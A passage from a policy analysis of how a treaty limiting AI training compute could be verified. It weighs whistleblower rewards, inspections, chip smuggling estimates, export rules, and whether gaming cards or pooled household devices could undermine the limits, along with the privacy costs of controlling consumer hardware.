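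Whistleblower rewards work regardless of which chips a project uses, because they rely on people. A project spread over many sites needs more people. If each of 100 workers had an independent 1% chance of reporting an illegal project, the chance that at least one would report it would be 63%.

Rahman models such rewards on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's program, which pays informants 10 to 30% of the resulting penalties and protects them from retaliation. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the US Senate has passed, would offer similar rewards for information about illegal chip exports. Rahman would extend them to information about unauthorized training.

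MIRI's researchers disagree about how useful whistleblowers would be against governments. Scher and colleagues rate them as very useful for checking another country's compliance, because foreign inspectors have few other ways to learn about a secret project. Rahman rates them as much less useful against states, because a program run by one country can't easily reach people inside another country's project. Rahman's rating seems safer for planning, since a government can choose loyal staff and punish their families if they report it. An international program that offered asylum might do better.

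Challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a site at short notice, also work on existing hardware. Rahman points to American and Russian inspections of each other's nuclear sites as a precedent. The New START treaty allowed each side 18 inspections a year. At that rate, visiting 12,500 small clusters once each would take almost 700 years, so inspectors would need either good leads or far more visits. One successful visit could expose the rest of a network, but Rahman cautions that a regulator may be unable to prove that a particular cluster belongs to a network.

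Financial intelligence can supply some of those leads. Banks already look for customers who split payments to stay below a reporting limit, and investigators could look for organizations that split their chip purchases the same way. Rahman thinks large purchases by private companies are easy to detect in market economies, but doesn't give the method a rating. A government could hide its purchases more easily by paying from a secret budget.

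| Measure | Against private violators | Against states | Burden on others | Works on chips already sold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location verification | High | Medium | Low | Registry yes, location checks on some chips |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Financial intelligence | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated | Yes |

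The ratings of effectiveness and burden are Rahman's judgments about measures that mostly don't exist yet. Rahman rates none of them as highly effective against a state. Rahman also recommends the memory limit on unregistered clusters, but advises against capping internet connections or monitoring internet traffic to find illegal training. Caps would disrupt ordinary users, and traffic monitoring probably wouldn't work.

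### What smuggling shows about tracing chips

Smuggling tests how well investigators can trace chips with today's tools. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents there by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's.

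Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways. It first added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. This gave a median of 530,000. It then estimated the number of dealers in China selling smuggled chips and how many each sold, which gave 700,000. The agreement is encouraging, but both methods depend partly on guesses. Epoch AI assumes that investigators detect between 10% and 80% of diverted chips, and it chose its central estimate of 25% partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

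Two alleged schemes make up about 90% of the chips in the known cases. One of them, involving the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, shows how comparing records can help. Megaspeed had reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 when it took inventory at the company's sites. The missing 50,000 may have an innocent explanation, and Epoch AI says it is possible that none of them reached China. A registry would routinely produce leads like this, but it might miss the smaller cases. Reporters found dozens of dealers, one of whom said that companies typically ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time.

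Epoch AI also notes that detecting smuggling afterwards is easier than intercepting a shipment, because catching one repeat offender can reveal years of earlier sales. Late discovery still helps export controls prevent future smuggling, but it may come too late for a treaty, because a hidden cluster could finish a training run before anyone traced the chips.

The test differs somewhat from a tiered regime. Smugglers did not face a chip registry or location checks, and reselling the chips inside China is legal. If China joined a treaty, its government would be obliged to help find hidden chips. But a treaty would also make those chips more valuable, and a government that wanted a secret reserve would have little reason to search hard.

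Plan A expects the two governments to miss only 1.5% of existing chips. Out of 20 million H100-equivalents, that would be 300,000, which is about the low end of Epoch AI's smuggling estimate and less than half the median. The figure looks optimistic unless China helps find most of the smuggled chips, and the United States would need some way to confirm that it had.

### Which duties exist in 2026?

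The United States has had no general requirement to report clusters since it revoked Executive Order 14110. Existing duties apply mainly to companies that train very large models or export chips. Rahman notes that the European Union's AI Act requires safety evaluations for general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, while California's SB 53 requires transparency and incident reports from developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A university with 24 chips is unlikely to come near either threshold.

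Export rules require more information about customers. In January 2026, the US Commerce Department began reviewing license applications for sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case. A Chinese buyer must show that it screens its own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) warns that the new requirements are difficult to audit and enforce once the chips are in China.

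The department's Bureau of Industry and Security looks for diverted chips using trade and license data, intelligence, tips from industry, companies' voluntary disclosures and visits to foreign buyers. Feldgoise told Tavenner that these methods catch smugglers but the system is struggling to enforce the rules on AI chips.

The proposed Chip Security Act would add location checks. As introduced in May 2025, it would also require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism for exported chips. The department could choose pings, inspections or another method.

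In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Laiba Rehman (2026) objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be random or at short notice. Rehman has no legal training, but the practical point is sound, because an owner who knows the inspection date can move the chips beforehand.

Accounts conflict on whether the industry considers the checks feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this.

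The annual defense bill before Congress in December 2026 includes language from the Chip Security Act, as Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026) reports. The committee's version covers chips that companies export or transfer within foreign countries, so it would not require American laboratories, hospitals or start-ups to report their domestic clusters.

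## How useful are consumer chips for AI?

A registry of AI chips would leave out billions of gaming cards, personal computers, phones and consoles. One published estimate puts the best gaming cards within a factor of ten of an AI chip's speed. Another is that training a frontier model would take 5 to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world. These estimates may both be right, though they seem to conflict, because the speed of one chip is a poor guide to how well a million of them work together. A machine that is nearly useless for training a large model may still run a trained one quite well.

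### One gaming card against one datacenter chip

Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090 went on sale in January 2025 as the company's fastest gaming card. Here are its published specifications beside those of the H100 and of the newer B300:

| | RTX 5090 | H100 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 16-bit speed (TFLOP/s) | 210 | 990 | 2,250 |
| Memory (GB) | 32 | 80 | about 260 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 1.8 | 3.35 | 8 |
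| Link to other chips (GB/s, both directions) | 128 | 900 | 1,800 |
| Approximate price | $2,000 at launch | $30,000 | $42,000 |

The B300's price is a rough guess based on *EV charging company plans to deploy 100,000 Nvidia GPUs in pods* (Tyson, 2026), which values the 48 datacenter chips in a roadside cabinet at $2 million or more.

An H100 is about 4.7 times as fast as the gaming card, and a B300 almost 11 times. Someone who helped draft MIRI's treaty similarly guessed that the best consumer cards are probably within a factor of ten of an H100. The same person thought an H100 might be anywhere from 3 to 300 times as good as most consumer laptops, and knew of no good published comparison covering many kinds of device. Ratios in the thousands usually come from comparing an H100 with a computer's central processor, which is misleading because most of a laptop's computing power is in its graphics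 processor.

The gaming card's speed also depends on how precisely it adds. It reaches 210 TFLOP/s when it keeps running totals as 32-bit numbers, as is usual in training, and twice that with less accurate 16-bit totals. An H100 runs at the same speed either way.

A card's memory limits the size of the model it can train. At Rahman's figure of 14 bytes per weight, an RTX 5090 has room to train a model of about 2.3 billion weights, an H100 5.7 billion and a B300 nearly 19 billion. The widest technical gap between gaming cards and datacenter chips is in the speed of the links that connect them to other chips. Gaming cards exchange data through the computer's general-purpose expansion slots, which are 14 times slower than a B300's dedicated connections.

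The gaming card beats the datacenter chips only on price. At its launch price, it offers about twice as much speed per dollar as a B300 and over three times as much as an H100. If a shortage doubled the card's price, the advantage over the B300 would disappear.

A single consumer card is too slow to undermine a limit on training. At half its peak speed, an RTX 5090 would need about three years to perform 10²² FLOP, the level above which MIRI's draft treaty requires approval. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, which the treaty would ban, would take about 300 years.

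### A datacenter full of gaming cards

A government or large company could buy gaming cards in bulk and connect them in a datacenter. IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* examines whether China could do this to get around US export rules, which restrict AI chips but largely exempt gaming cards. The study predates the release of GPT-5 in 2025.

The IAPS researchers reviewed the technical literature and interviewed experts in distributed computing to find out how well gaming cards handle large AI jobs. They then simulated how many cards Chinese buyers could collect by 2035, in three scenarios:

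- **Baseline:** Buyers import cards legally and try not to provoke stricter controls.
- **Massive investment:** Buyers spend heavily and keep broad access to the market. IAPS considers this implausible, because the United States would probably respond, and treats it as an upper bound.
- **Improved enforcement:** Buyers have less access to legal imports and have to smuggle some of the cards.

The study estimates that datacenter chips would train large models about three times as fast as consumer cards in 2025 and about five times as fast in 2035. It also estimates that a high-end consumer card costs less than a tenth as much as a datacenter chip. Consumer cards would therefore provide over three times as much training per dollar in 2025, and about twice as much in 2035 if the price ratio stayed the same. IAPS found an advantage of three to six times based on theoretical speed alone. These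 figures count only the price of the chips. It takes nearly five RTX 5090s to match an H100, and together they use about four times as much electricity.

IAPS concludes that a well-funded effort could build a supercomputer from hundreds of thousands or even millions of consumer cards over ten years. Better policy and enforcement could cut the number of cards by roughly a factor of three. The cards would probably provide a fifth or less of the computing power IAPS expected from China's own AI chips. They would be enough to replicate GPT-4 quickly and, within five years, to train a model with the compute IAPS anticipated for GPT-5, but not to keep up with frontier models.

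The practical obstacles to using gaming cards in datacenters seem manageable. The cards fit poorly in servers, their drivers cause problems in large systems, and Nvidia's license forbids datacenter use, which limits support and warranties. IAPS thinks a substantial engineering effort could overcome these problems. News reports have described Chinese workshops refitting gaming cards with more memory or a more suitable shape, and resellers stockpiling the modified cards.

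The forecast of a threefold gap looks low for the newest hardware. A B300 scores more than four times as high as an RTX 5090 on every technical measure in the table, and almost 11 times as high on speed. IAPS expected datacenter chips to improve faster, partly because manufacturers want businesses to buy the more expensive product. Nvidia has deliberately limited the AI performance of some gaming cards. The study warns that this could reverse if gaming cards became the only product American companies could sell to China for AI.

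Smuggling has also given Chinese buyers a better alternative to gaming cards. A million RTX 5090s have the theoretical speed of about 212,000 H100s, roughly a third of Epoch AI's median estimate for the AI chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025. IAPS expected the use of gaming cards to depend on alternatives like smuggled chips, and above all on China's own chips. Under a treaty that put every AI chip in a monitored building, gaming cards might be the only alternative left. Training runs on them would then be a concern even if they fell behind the frontier, since outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twenty times the size of run that MIRI's draft would ban.

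### Five to ten percent of the world's devices

Most consumer chips are in people's homes and pockets, where nobody can connect them with fast cables. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) recommends calling training "distributed" when it is spread over several large clusters and "decentralised" when a community of participants contributes the hardware, two situations that people often confuse. Training on a stockpile like the one IAPS describes is much closer to ordinary datacenter training than to either.

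Plan A's figure of 5 to 10% applies to devices that stay with their owners. Astral Codex Ten reports the figure but doesn't show how the AI Futures Project arrived at it. A rough calculation can still show what would have to be true for the estimate to hold.

The largest decentralized training run used about 5 × 10²³ FLOP. If that is 0.1% of frontier scale, a frontier run takes about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and finishing it in 100 days requires a sustained 5.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Suppose the world has 5 billion phones that average 1 TFLOP/s and 1.5 billion computers that average 3 TFLOP/s. Their combined speed is 9.5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, equal to nearly 10 million H100s. About 0.6% of these devices, running constantly at full speed, would provide enough computing power for the frontier run.

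| Average speed achieved, as a share of the theoretical maximum | Share of the world's phones and computers needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 6% |
| 3% | 20% |
| 1% | 61% |

On these assumptions, Plan A's range implies that the average device achieves 6 to 12% of its theoretical speed, averaged over all hours, including those when it is switched off or in use for other tasks.

The assumed speeds are at least of the right order of magnitude. The article *I can do it with a distributed heart* equates one of Nvidia's most capable chips with about 300 top-end iPhones. If that chip is an H100, each phone runs at 3.3 TFLOP/s, and most phones in use are older or cheaper. *GPT@home*, a post by Gensyn, a company that promotes decentralized training, says the Folding@home project reached 2.4 exaFLOPS during the COVID pandemic by using 2 million volunteers' devices to simulate proteins. That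 averages 1.2 TFLOP/s per device.

Folding@home, an unusually large volunteer computing project, had fifteen times the power of the largest supercomputer of its day. A frontier training run would need 24 times Folding@home's speed, even if coordinating the devices wasted no computing power. Astral Codex Ten argues that a government might barely manage to enlist 5 to 10% of the world's devices, but could not do it secretly. The claim about secrecy seems right, since the effort would involve more than 300 million devices.

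A frontier run is too large a benchmark for MIRI's draft treaty, though, because the treaty's limit is only one five-hundredth of the run in this calculation. Plan A's estimate implies that devices would reach 6 to 12% of their theoretical speed. At that efficiency, about 650,000 to 1.3 million average devices could complete a run at the treaty's limit in 100 days, and Folding@home had more devices than that. Whether pooled devices can undermine a treaty therefore depends heavily on whether they can come close to that efficiency.

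### Why raw totals mislead

Folding@home could send each volunteer a separate piece of work, so the machines didn't have to communicate with each other. When training an AI model, all the devices have to contribute to the same set of weights, and most of them have too little memory to hold a complete copy.

Training a model the size of Covenant-72B requires about 1 TB of memory, at 14 bytes per weight. A single copy would fill 32 RTX 5090s or about 250 phones with 4 GB of free memory each.

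Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* describes how developers can split a model between machines. Each machine holds a few of the model's layers and passes its intermediate results to the next machine. The memory of a single machine then no longer limits the model's size. However, the machines have to exchange data for every token, whereas machines that each hold a full copy of the model can work alone for many training steps.

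Home internet connections are badly suited to this. Each layer of a model with Covenant's dimensions produces 8,192 numbers per token, or 16 KB at two bytes each. A card in the middle of the chain sends 16 KB to the next card and, when the training step works backward to calculate the gradients, another 16 KB to the previous one. At 57 Mbit/s, the average American upload speed, a home could send the data for about 220 tokens per second. An RTX 5090 running at half its peak speed could process about 7,800, so it would sit idle 97% of the time.

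Better compression could change that figure greatly. Epoch AI reports that one low-communication method, combined with 4-bit gradients and sending data while the chips compute, cuts the bandwidth needed by a factor of 100. That result applies to machines that each hold a complete copy of the model. When a model is split across machines, developers have to compress the intermediate results instead, and errors introduced at one machine pass through all the others. If developers could shrink these results 36-fold without harming the model, the home connection in this example would keep up with the card.

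Consumer devices are also unreliable, because people turn off their computers, start games and carry their phones out of range. If each of the 32 machines that together hold a copy is available 95% of the time, and they fail independently, all 32 are available at once only 19% of the time. For 250 phones, the chance is practically zero. The project would have to keep spare copies of each part, which uses more devices, or constantly move work between machines.

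Chips in a datacenter are usually identical and run at the same speed. In a chain of different home computers, the slowest one limits the speed of the whole chain, unless software gives it a smaller share of the model. *I can do it with a distributed heart* adds that typical consumer devices can't store the training data, so the organizers would have to keep sending it out in portions. This is a minor burden for text, which is compact, but large collections of images or video would compete with everything else sent over the same connection.

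These losses multiply. A device available for half the day that spends 97% of that time waiting achieves less than 1% of its theoretical speed, even before allowing for spares. At 1%, a frontier run would need more than half of the world's phones and computers. Plan A's range therefore looks too low for a simple system over today's home connections, though it could be about right for one with very good compression. No published test on ordinary household devices shows which case is more realistic.

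### Running finished models

Inference avoids most of these difficulties because one machine can answer a question on its own. The most ambitious estimate of its potential comes from a Stanford University paper, *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference*, in which Dunnmon, Narayan and colleagues calculate that using the AI processors in American personal computers would add 30 to 40% to the country's inference capacity. They want the United States to use this capacity to compete with China without waiting for new datacenters and power lines.

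The calculation assumes 70 million suitable computers, each performing 150 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and 14 million datacenter accelerators, each performing 2,000 trillion. The computers' combined capacity would then be 37.5% of the accelerators'. Phones, tablets and consoles would add to that share.

The assumed average of 150 trillion operations per second looks high. Of the 70 million machines, about 40 million are Macs and 10 million are laptops with small AI processors. Apple rates the AI processor in its M4 chip at 38 trillion operations per second. If these 50 million machines average 40 trillion, the other 20 million, which have Nvidia RTX graphics, would have to average 425 trillion to bring the overall average to 150 trillion. That is about half the speed of an RTX 5090, and most gaming computers are far slower. If the gaming machines averaged 200 trillion, the local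 share would be about 21%.

The share also shrinks quickly as companies build datacenters. If the American fleet grew 3.3-fold a year, like the world's total, while the number of personal computers stayed the same, the original 37.5% would fall to about 11% within a year.

Arithmetic speed isn't the best measure of a chip for inference. In November 2026 Epoch AI published an index that also compares chips by their memory and the communication between them. To produce each token, a chip must read the weights it needs from memory. A datacenter chip can read them once and use them for many customers at once, but a home computer usually serves one person, so its arithmetic units are idle much of the time. Dunnmon and colleagues acknowledge that datacenter chips do at least 1.4 times more useful work per unit of power than consumer chips do, even when running the same model.

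Their main argument is that smaller models can handle easy questions. In the tests they cite, a group of models with no more than 20 billion weights correctly answered 88.7% of real questions that needed only one reply. Software that sent each question to the smallest capable model, and used the datacenter when necessary, cut computing by 62% and cost by 59%. The tests covered chat and reasoning questions, but not long tasks in which a model writes software or operates a computer for hours. Those tasks are more relevant to the dangers that worry the treaty's drafters.

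### What fits on one machine?

Memory sets a firm limit on the models a household can run. Developers often compress finished models to about four bits, or half a byte, per weight, usually with some loss of quality. At that compression, an RTX 5090 can hold a model of about 50 billion weights, with some memory left for the conversation. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, one of the open-weight models in the Stanford calculation, takes 10 to 13 GB and runs on a good laptop.

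Some desktop computers can hold far more. In 2025, Apple began selling a version of its Mac Studio with 512 GB of memory. At four bits per weight, DeepSeek-R1 takes up about 336 GB, so the whole model fits. R1 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token, so the computer must read about 18.5 GB per token. With a memory bandwidth of 819 GB/s, it can produce at most 44 tokens per second, which is faster than most people read.

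Households couldn't run the largest open-weight models of late 2026 on a single machine, because the models' weights take up about a terabyte. They could run a model that had been close to the frontier less than two years earlier. Adapting a model is also possible on a small scale. Brookings' *How AI's future will echo the rise of the PC* predicts that companies will keep training the core models centrally while personal devices fine-tune them and add private information.

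### Why a poor training chip can still matter

An RTX 5090 at half its peak speed would need about 1,200 years to train DeepSeek-R1. Generating a thousand-token answer with the trained model takes about 7 × 10¹³ FLOP, which the same card could do in less than a second if it had enough memory.

If a dangerous model's weights became public and the model fitted on consumer hardware, each user could run it on their own machine without a network or cluster. The 97% idle time in the earlier example would therefore not apply.

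How much damage AI on consumer chips could do depends on how many copies of a model the harm requires. A criminal who wants help breaking into a company's network may need only one copy, which a single desktop computer could run. An attempt to automate AI research would probably need thousands of copies working quickly for months, and datacenters are much better suited to running them. Consumer hardware is therefore a bigger obstacle to preventing misuse by individuals than to preventing a secret national project.

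Pooled consumer devices also suit reinforcement learning better than pretraining, because each device can attempt tasks on its own.

### Engineering limits and future algorithms

Several of the open questions are engineering questions that researchers could answer with existing equipment. They could measure how fast a representative range of laptops, phones and gaming cards trains and runs current models. They could also test how far developers can compress the data that passes between the parts of a split model, and how many spare devices a project needs when participants keep dropping out. The answers might raise or lower Plan A's figure of 5 to 10% by a factor of ten, but they would probably stay valid for several years. Astral Codex Ten reports that the computing power of consumer hardware is growing so slowly that it will not double until the mid-2030s, unless AI causes an economic boom.

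Better algorithms could have a much larger effect. If the computation needed for a model as capable as today's best keeps falling by a factor of three each year, Plan A's 5 to 10% will shrink to between 0.02 and 0.04% within five years. That is roughly 1.3 to 2.7 million devices, about the size of Folding@home.

A sudden breakthrough is harder to allow for than steady progress. In the discussion under *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, one participant argues that radically better designs that work with far less than frontier compute have been rare, and sees no strong reason to expect more of them under the plan. The historical record is a sensible starting point, but people did the research in that period, so it would be a weaker guide if AI systems did most of the research.

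For inference, the main unknown is how small a dangerous model can be. Dunnmon and colleagues report that local AI did 5.3 times as much useful work per unit of power in 2025 as in 2023. Better models accounted for a factor of 3.1 and better chips for a factor of 1.7. The same gaming card will therefore probably run more capable models in 2028 than it does now.

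## What could be done about consumer hardware?

Monitoring consumer hardware can range from counting chips as they leave the factory to installing software on every phone to report what the phone computes. The main proposals include only the milder measures. MIRI's draft treaty leaves ordinary devices almost entirely alone, and Plan A calls for action only if factories start making far more of them.

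### From the factory to the device

The least intrusive measure is to count total production. Few companies design advanced chips, and few factories make them. Plan A would already have inspectors in the factories that make AI chips, and they could also count gaming chips there without learning who buys them. Plan A's rule for consumer hardware depends on such a count. IAPS recommends a narrower version, in which US export officials track how many gaming cards reach countries of concern and whether buyers there use them for large AI jobs.

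Monitoring bulk purchases would identify some of the buyers. Under MIRI's draft treaty, governments would make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent. If gaming cards count, an order of five RTX 5090s, about $10,000 at launch prices, exceeds that threshold. A school or an animation studio could easily place such an order. A cluster would need 76 of these cards, or about $150,000 worth, to exceed 16 H100-equivalents, the level above which it would have to move into a monitored facility under the treaty.

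Governments could also oversee the online marketplaces where people rent out their gaming cards. The owner installs the marketplace's software, which receives jobs from customers and returns the results. The operator therefore knows which machines are working for the same customer, and could report any job that used more than a set number of cards. Few households would notice, since renting out a card seems to earn little. One owner of a mid-range card found that it would earn a few dollars a month, barely more than the electricity cost. Both plans concentrate on chip makers, large buyers and datacenters, so a marketplace rule would largely be an addition to them.

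Software or circuits on the device itself would be the most intrusive kind of monitoring. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how an AI chip could report the amount of computing in a job, the data it used and the training technique. On a laptop, the same reports would describe what a private person does at home, and neither plan includes them.

### Exempting devices but not warehouses

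The simplest policy is to exempt consumer chips. The designers of FlexHEG, a proposed security module that would enforce rules inside AI chips, think this is likely to be feasible. Most consumer devices are poor at training large models, and a treaty would probably lose public support if it threatened people's computers.

An exemption for devices in homes doesn't have to cover a warehouse full of gaming cards. MIRI's rule already separates the two because it applies to the total capacity of a cluster.

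Export rules have to classify each chip before anyone knows where it will end up. IAPS recommends that the United States keep classifying chips by whether the manufacturer designs or markets them for datacenters, at least for now. It would prefer a technical definition, but knows of none that chip designers couldn't get around.

Some hobbyists would exempt any hardware that can run from an ordinary American wall socket, however fast it becomes. Such a socket can supply about 1.4 kilowatts continuously, enough for two RTX 5090s but not for an eight-chip AI server. The rule is easy to understand, but it would exempt more computing power every year as chips did more work per watt.

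### Plan A's trigger

Plan A, which Scott Alexander described in Astral Codex Ten in July 2026, would initially exempt consumer hardware. If consumer production seemed on track to roughly double from its current level, governments might have to cap it with tradable permits, redesign the chips so that they can't train AI, or both. At current growth rates, production would reach that level in the mid-2030s, which implies growth of about 8% a year.

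The figure comes from Alexander's summary and is approximate. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, quotes the plan's text on permits, but only for robots and AI compute. Under these permits, production can at most quadruple each year. In 2032, the scenario allows the United States 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents, and a permit for one robot costs about $200,000.

The mid-2030s date also fits badly with the rest of the scenario, in which American output grows by more than 80% a year from 2033. If consumer electronics sales grew as fast, they would double in about 14 months. Alexander acknowledges that a boom would bring the date forward. Since Plan A includes one, its supporters should plan to reach the trigger around 2033, with far less warning than 8% growth would give.

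A trigger based only on hardware production doesn't account for better algorithms. If these keep cutting the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of three a year, the effect is the same as doubling the hardware in under eight months. Plan A would slow this research, but even efficiency gains of 20% a year would compound to a factor of five over nine years.

A better trigger would combine the computing power of all devices in use with an estimate of algorithmic progress, and compare the result with the smallest training run that governments consider dangerous. Officials could measure the computing power fairly well, but the estimate of algorithmic progress would be much more open to dispute.

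Waiting for a trigger has a political advantage, because people who disagree about AI can agree on the trigger in advance. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, suggests naming events that would justify a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25%. Skeptics could accept the deal because they expect the events not to happen, and people worried about AI could accept it because they expect that they will. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, which quotes Buterin, welcomes the idea but asks who would honor the deal, given how often people have crossed earlier red lines.

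### Tradable permits

Under cap-and-trade, a regulator would limit the total computing power of the consumer devices sold each year and issue permits for that amount. Manufacturers could buy permits from one another. If a permit for 1 TFLOP/s cost $1, permits would add about $1 to the price of an average phone and $210 to the price of an RTX 5090, so gamers, film editors and small laboratories would pay most of the cost. A cap on the number of devices would be easier to administer, but it would encourage manufacturers to make each device faster.

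The price of a permit would depend on how far demand exceeded the cap. If consumers spent a fixed total on devices and wanted 50% more computing power than the cap allowed, prices would have to rise by 50%. In a boom that raised demand by 80% a year, prices under a fixed cap would have to rise just as fast, although incomes would be growing too.

*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) argues for market incentives to make AI more efficient, so that it uses less energy and academics and smaller companies can afford to take part. A cap on consumer chips might instead reduce access, because it would raise the price of the hardware that small laboratories can afford.

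The United States and China would also have to agree on national shares. The LessWrong review predicts that the robot cap will be the hardest part of Plan A to negotiate, because no obvious formula balances the two countries' interests. Consumer chips would raise the same problem, since equal limits per person would give China about four times the American allowance, while limits based on current sales would preserve any existing lead.

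A cap on sales would also leave the factories in place. *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, part of the annotated draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that AI chips typically last only a few years, while a factory can produce them for many more. It therefore recommends stricter limits on manufacturing equipment than on chips. A country that left the agreement could use idle consumer-chip factories to make AI chips, at least where the production lines are similar.

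One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement would go much further by destroying the most advanced chip factories and the machines that equip them. The commenter estimates that rebuilding them would take 10 to 20 years and doubts that the effects outside the AI industry would be very large. One of Plan A's authors called the idea plausibly as good as Plan A, but pictured a future in which people had "learned to live without computers", which would affect consumers far more than any permit.

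### Redesigned chips and three precedents

Alexander expects that manufacturers would rather redesign their devices than pay a lasting tax. Governments could cap sales of devices with the old design but not the new one, which would give every manufacturer a reason to switch.

A consumer chip that can't train AI at all is probably unrealistic, because training and graphics both consist largely of multiplications and additions, and many games now use AI to sharpen their images. A more realistic goal is a chip that trains slowly and does everything else well. Nvidia's gaming cards already fit this description to some extent. They run at half speed when they keep the more exact running totals that training usually uses. If that mode ran at a tenth of its present speed, ordinary training would take ten times as long and most games would hardly change. The limit would be much less effective if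 developers learned to train with less exact totals.

A redesign would also take years to have much effect. The notes to MIRI's draft estimate that AI chips with built-in security features would take four years to develop. If new consumer chips took as long, and people keep their devices for about five years, replacing most devices would take about nine years. To finish by 2035, manufacturers would have to start work now, long before production came near Plan A's trigger.

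Restrictions on gaming cards have a mixed record. In October 2023, the US Commerce Department extended its export controls on China to the fastest gaming cards. The rule scored chips by multiplying their speed by the number of bits in each operation, and set the limit for gaming cards at 4,800, about 30% of an H100's score. Nvidia's RTX 4090 exceeded this limit by about 10%. Later that year, Nvidia announced a version for China with 11% fewer processing cores, which scored just under the limit, so Chinese customers lost little performance.

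Nvidia's own ban on using gaming cards in datacenters has been weaker. Since late 2017, the license for the cards' software has forbidden this use, with an exception for cryptocurrency. The largest cloud companies mostly offer datacenter chips, but smaller ones openly rent out servers full of gaming cards. A license is a private contract, so it restrains only companies that fear a lawsuit or need Nvidia's support.

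The closest precedent for a redesign is Nvidia's mining limiter. In February 2021, during a severe shortage of graphics cards, the company released the RTX 3060 with a feature that detected the calculations used to mine Ethereum and halved the card's mining speed without slowing games. The limiter failed on that card within weeks, and a stronger version on later cards lasted about a year. Ethereum abandoned mining in September 2022, which removed the reason for the limiter.

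AI training would be harder to recognize than Ethereum mining, which was a single, fixed calculation. Training methods change constantly and share most of their arithmetic with permitted uses. Chinese buyers couldn't restore the processing cores that Nvidia left out in 2023, so physical limits look more durable than features designed to recognize a forbidden task. But physical limits also slow down permitted work.

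### The case against controlling personal computers

Critics of Plan A argue that government control over computing endangers a free society, even if it starts with datacenters. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* quotes at length the writer Ramez Naam, who says the proposals violate "at minimum the spirit of the 1st and 4th Amendments", which protect Americans from limits on speech and from unreasonable searches. Naam accepts that the planners want to prevent authoritarianism but calls their proposals "profoundly authoritarian" and says that good intentions led to authoritarianism many times in the 20th century. Naam wants AI safety to preserve private, decentralized technology, with power divided among companies, citizens and governments.

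*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's Plan A, helps explain why personal hardware matters. Under the plan, governments could physically read nearly everything people type into an AI system. The plan promises some services that keep no data, but the critic finds that it limits them to 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, compared with 100 million that would offer partial protection and up to 100 billion with no such promise. The plan also expects people to use AI for almost all important work, including running businesses and political campaigns. The critic compares this to giving the government access to every file on everyone's computer, and sees nothing that would hold either government to its privacy promises.

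Under Plan A's ban on new open-weight models, anyone who wanted to use an AI in complete privacy would have to run an old model on their own machine. If governments later made personal computers scarce or bad at AI, people could lose that option too.

Restrictions could also spread to ordinary computers. Once a government sets a limit, manufacturers have an incentive to sell chips just below it, as Nvidia did in 2023, and regulators would then be tempted to keep lowering it. Hobbyists who build home servers from second-hand datacenter parts would be affected first, and some object on principle to any chip that restricts what its owner can compute.

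Responding to the critique, one of Plan A's authors argued that surveillance would probably be worse under most rival plans, because fewer companies and countries would have advanced AI and the public would know less about it. The author added that Plan A would still work without the ban on open-weight models and with a much larger share of private use. This is a significant concession, because those two changes would remove two of the critic's main complaints.

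### Does Alexander's reply hold after the trigger?

Alexander answers that the rules would fall on factories, large buyers and datacenters, and that nobody would need a license for a phone or laptop. He compares them to the American rules that require manufacturers and pharmacies handling medicines such as Xanax to register and submit to inspections. Those rules cause paperwork and occasional severe shortages, but a month's supply costs only $14, and few people would say they have created a police state. He guesses that AI chip companies would move from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of regulatory burden among American industries, and that chip prices would rise a few percent.

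The comparison is less reassuring than he suggests, because the rules for these medicines do apply to individuals. Pharmacies enter each sale in a database that every doctor in the state can search, and possessing the medicines without a prescription is a crime. A similar system for consumer hardware would require a register of owners, which Plan A does not propose.

Before the trigger, his reply is sound for consumer devices. Afterward, whether it held would depend on which measure governments chose. Permits and taxes would still apply to manufacturers and wouldn't require surveillance of who owned what, though the cost could be much more than a few percent.

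Redesigning consumer chips would affect every new device. A chip that is slow at training would not be surveillance, because it sends no reports to anyone, but its owner would lose some lawful uses, such as adapting a small model to private data. A chip that tried to recognize forbidden work would be more worrying, because it would need software that the owner couldn't change. A later government could order the manufacturer to make that software detect other kinds of work.

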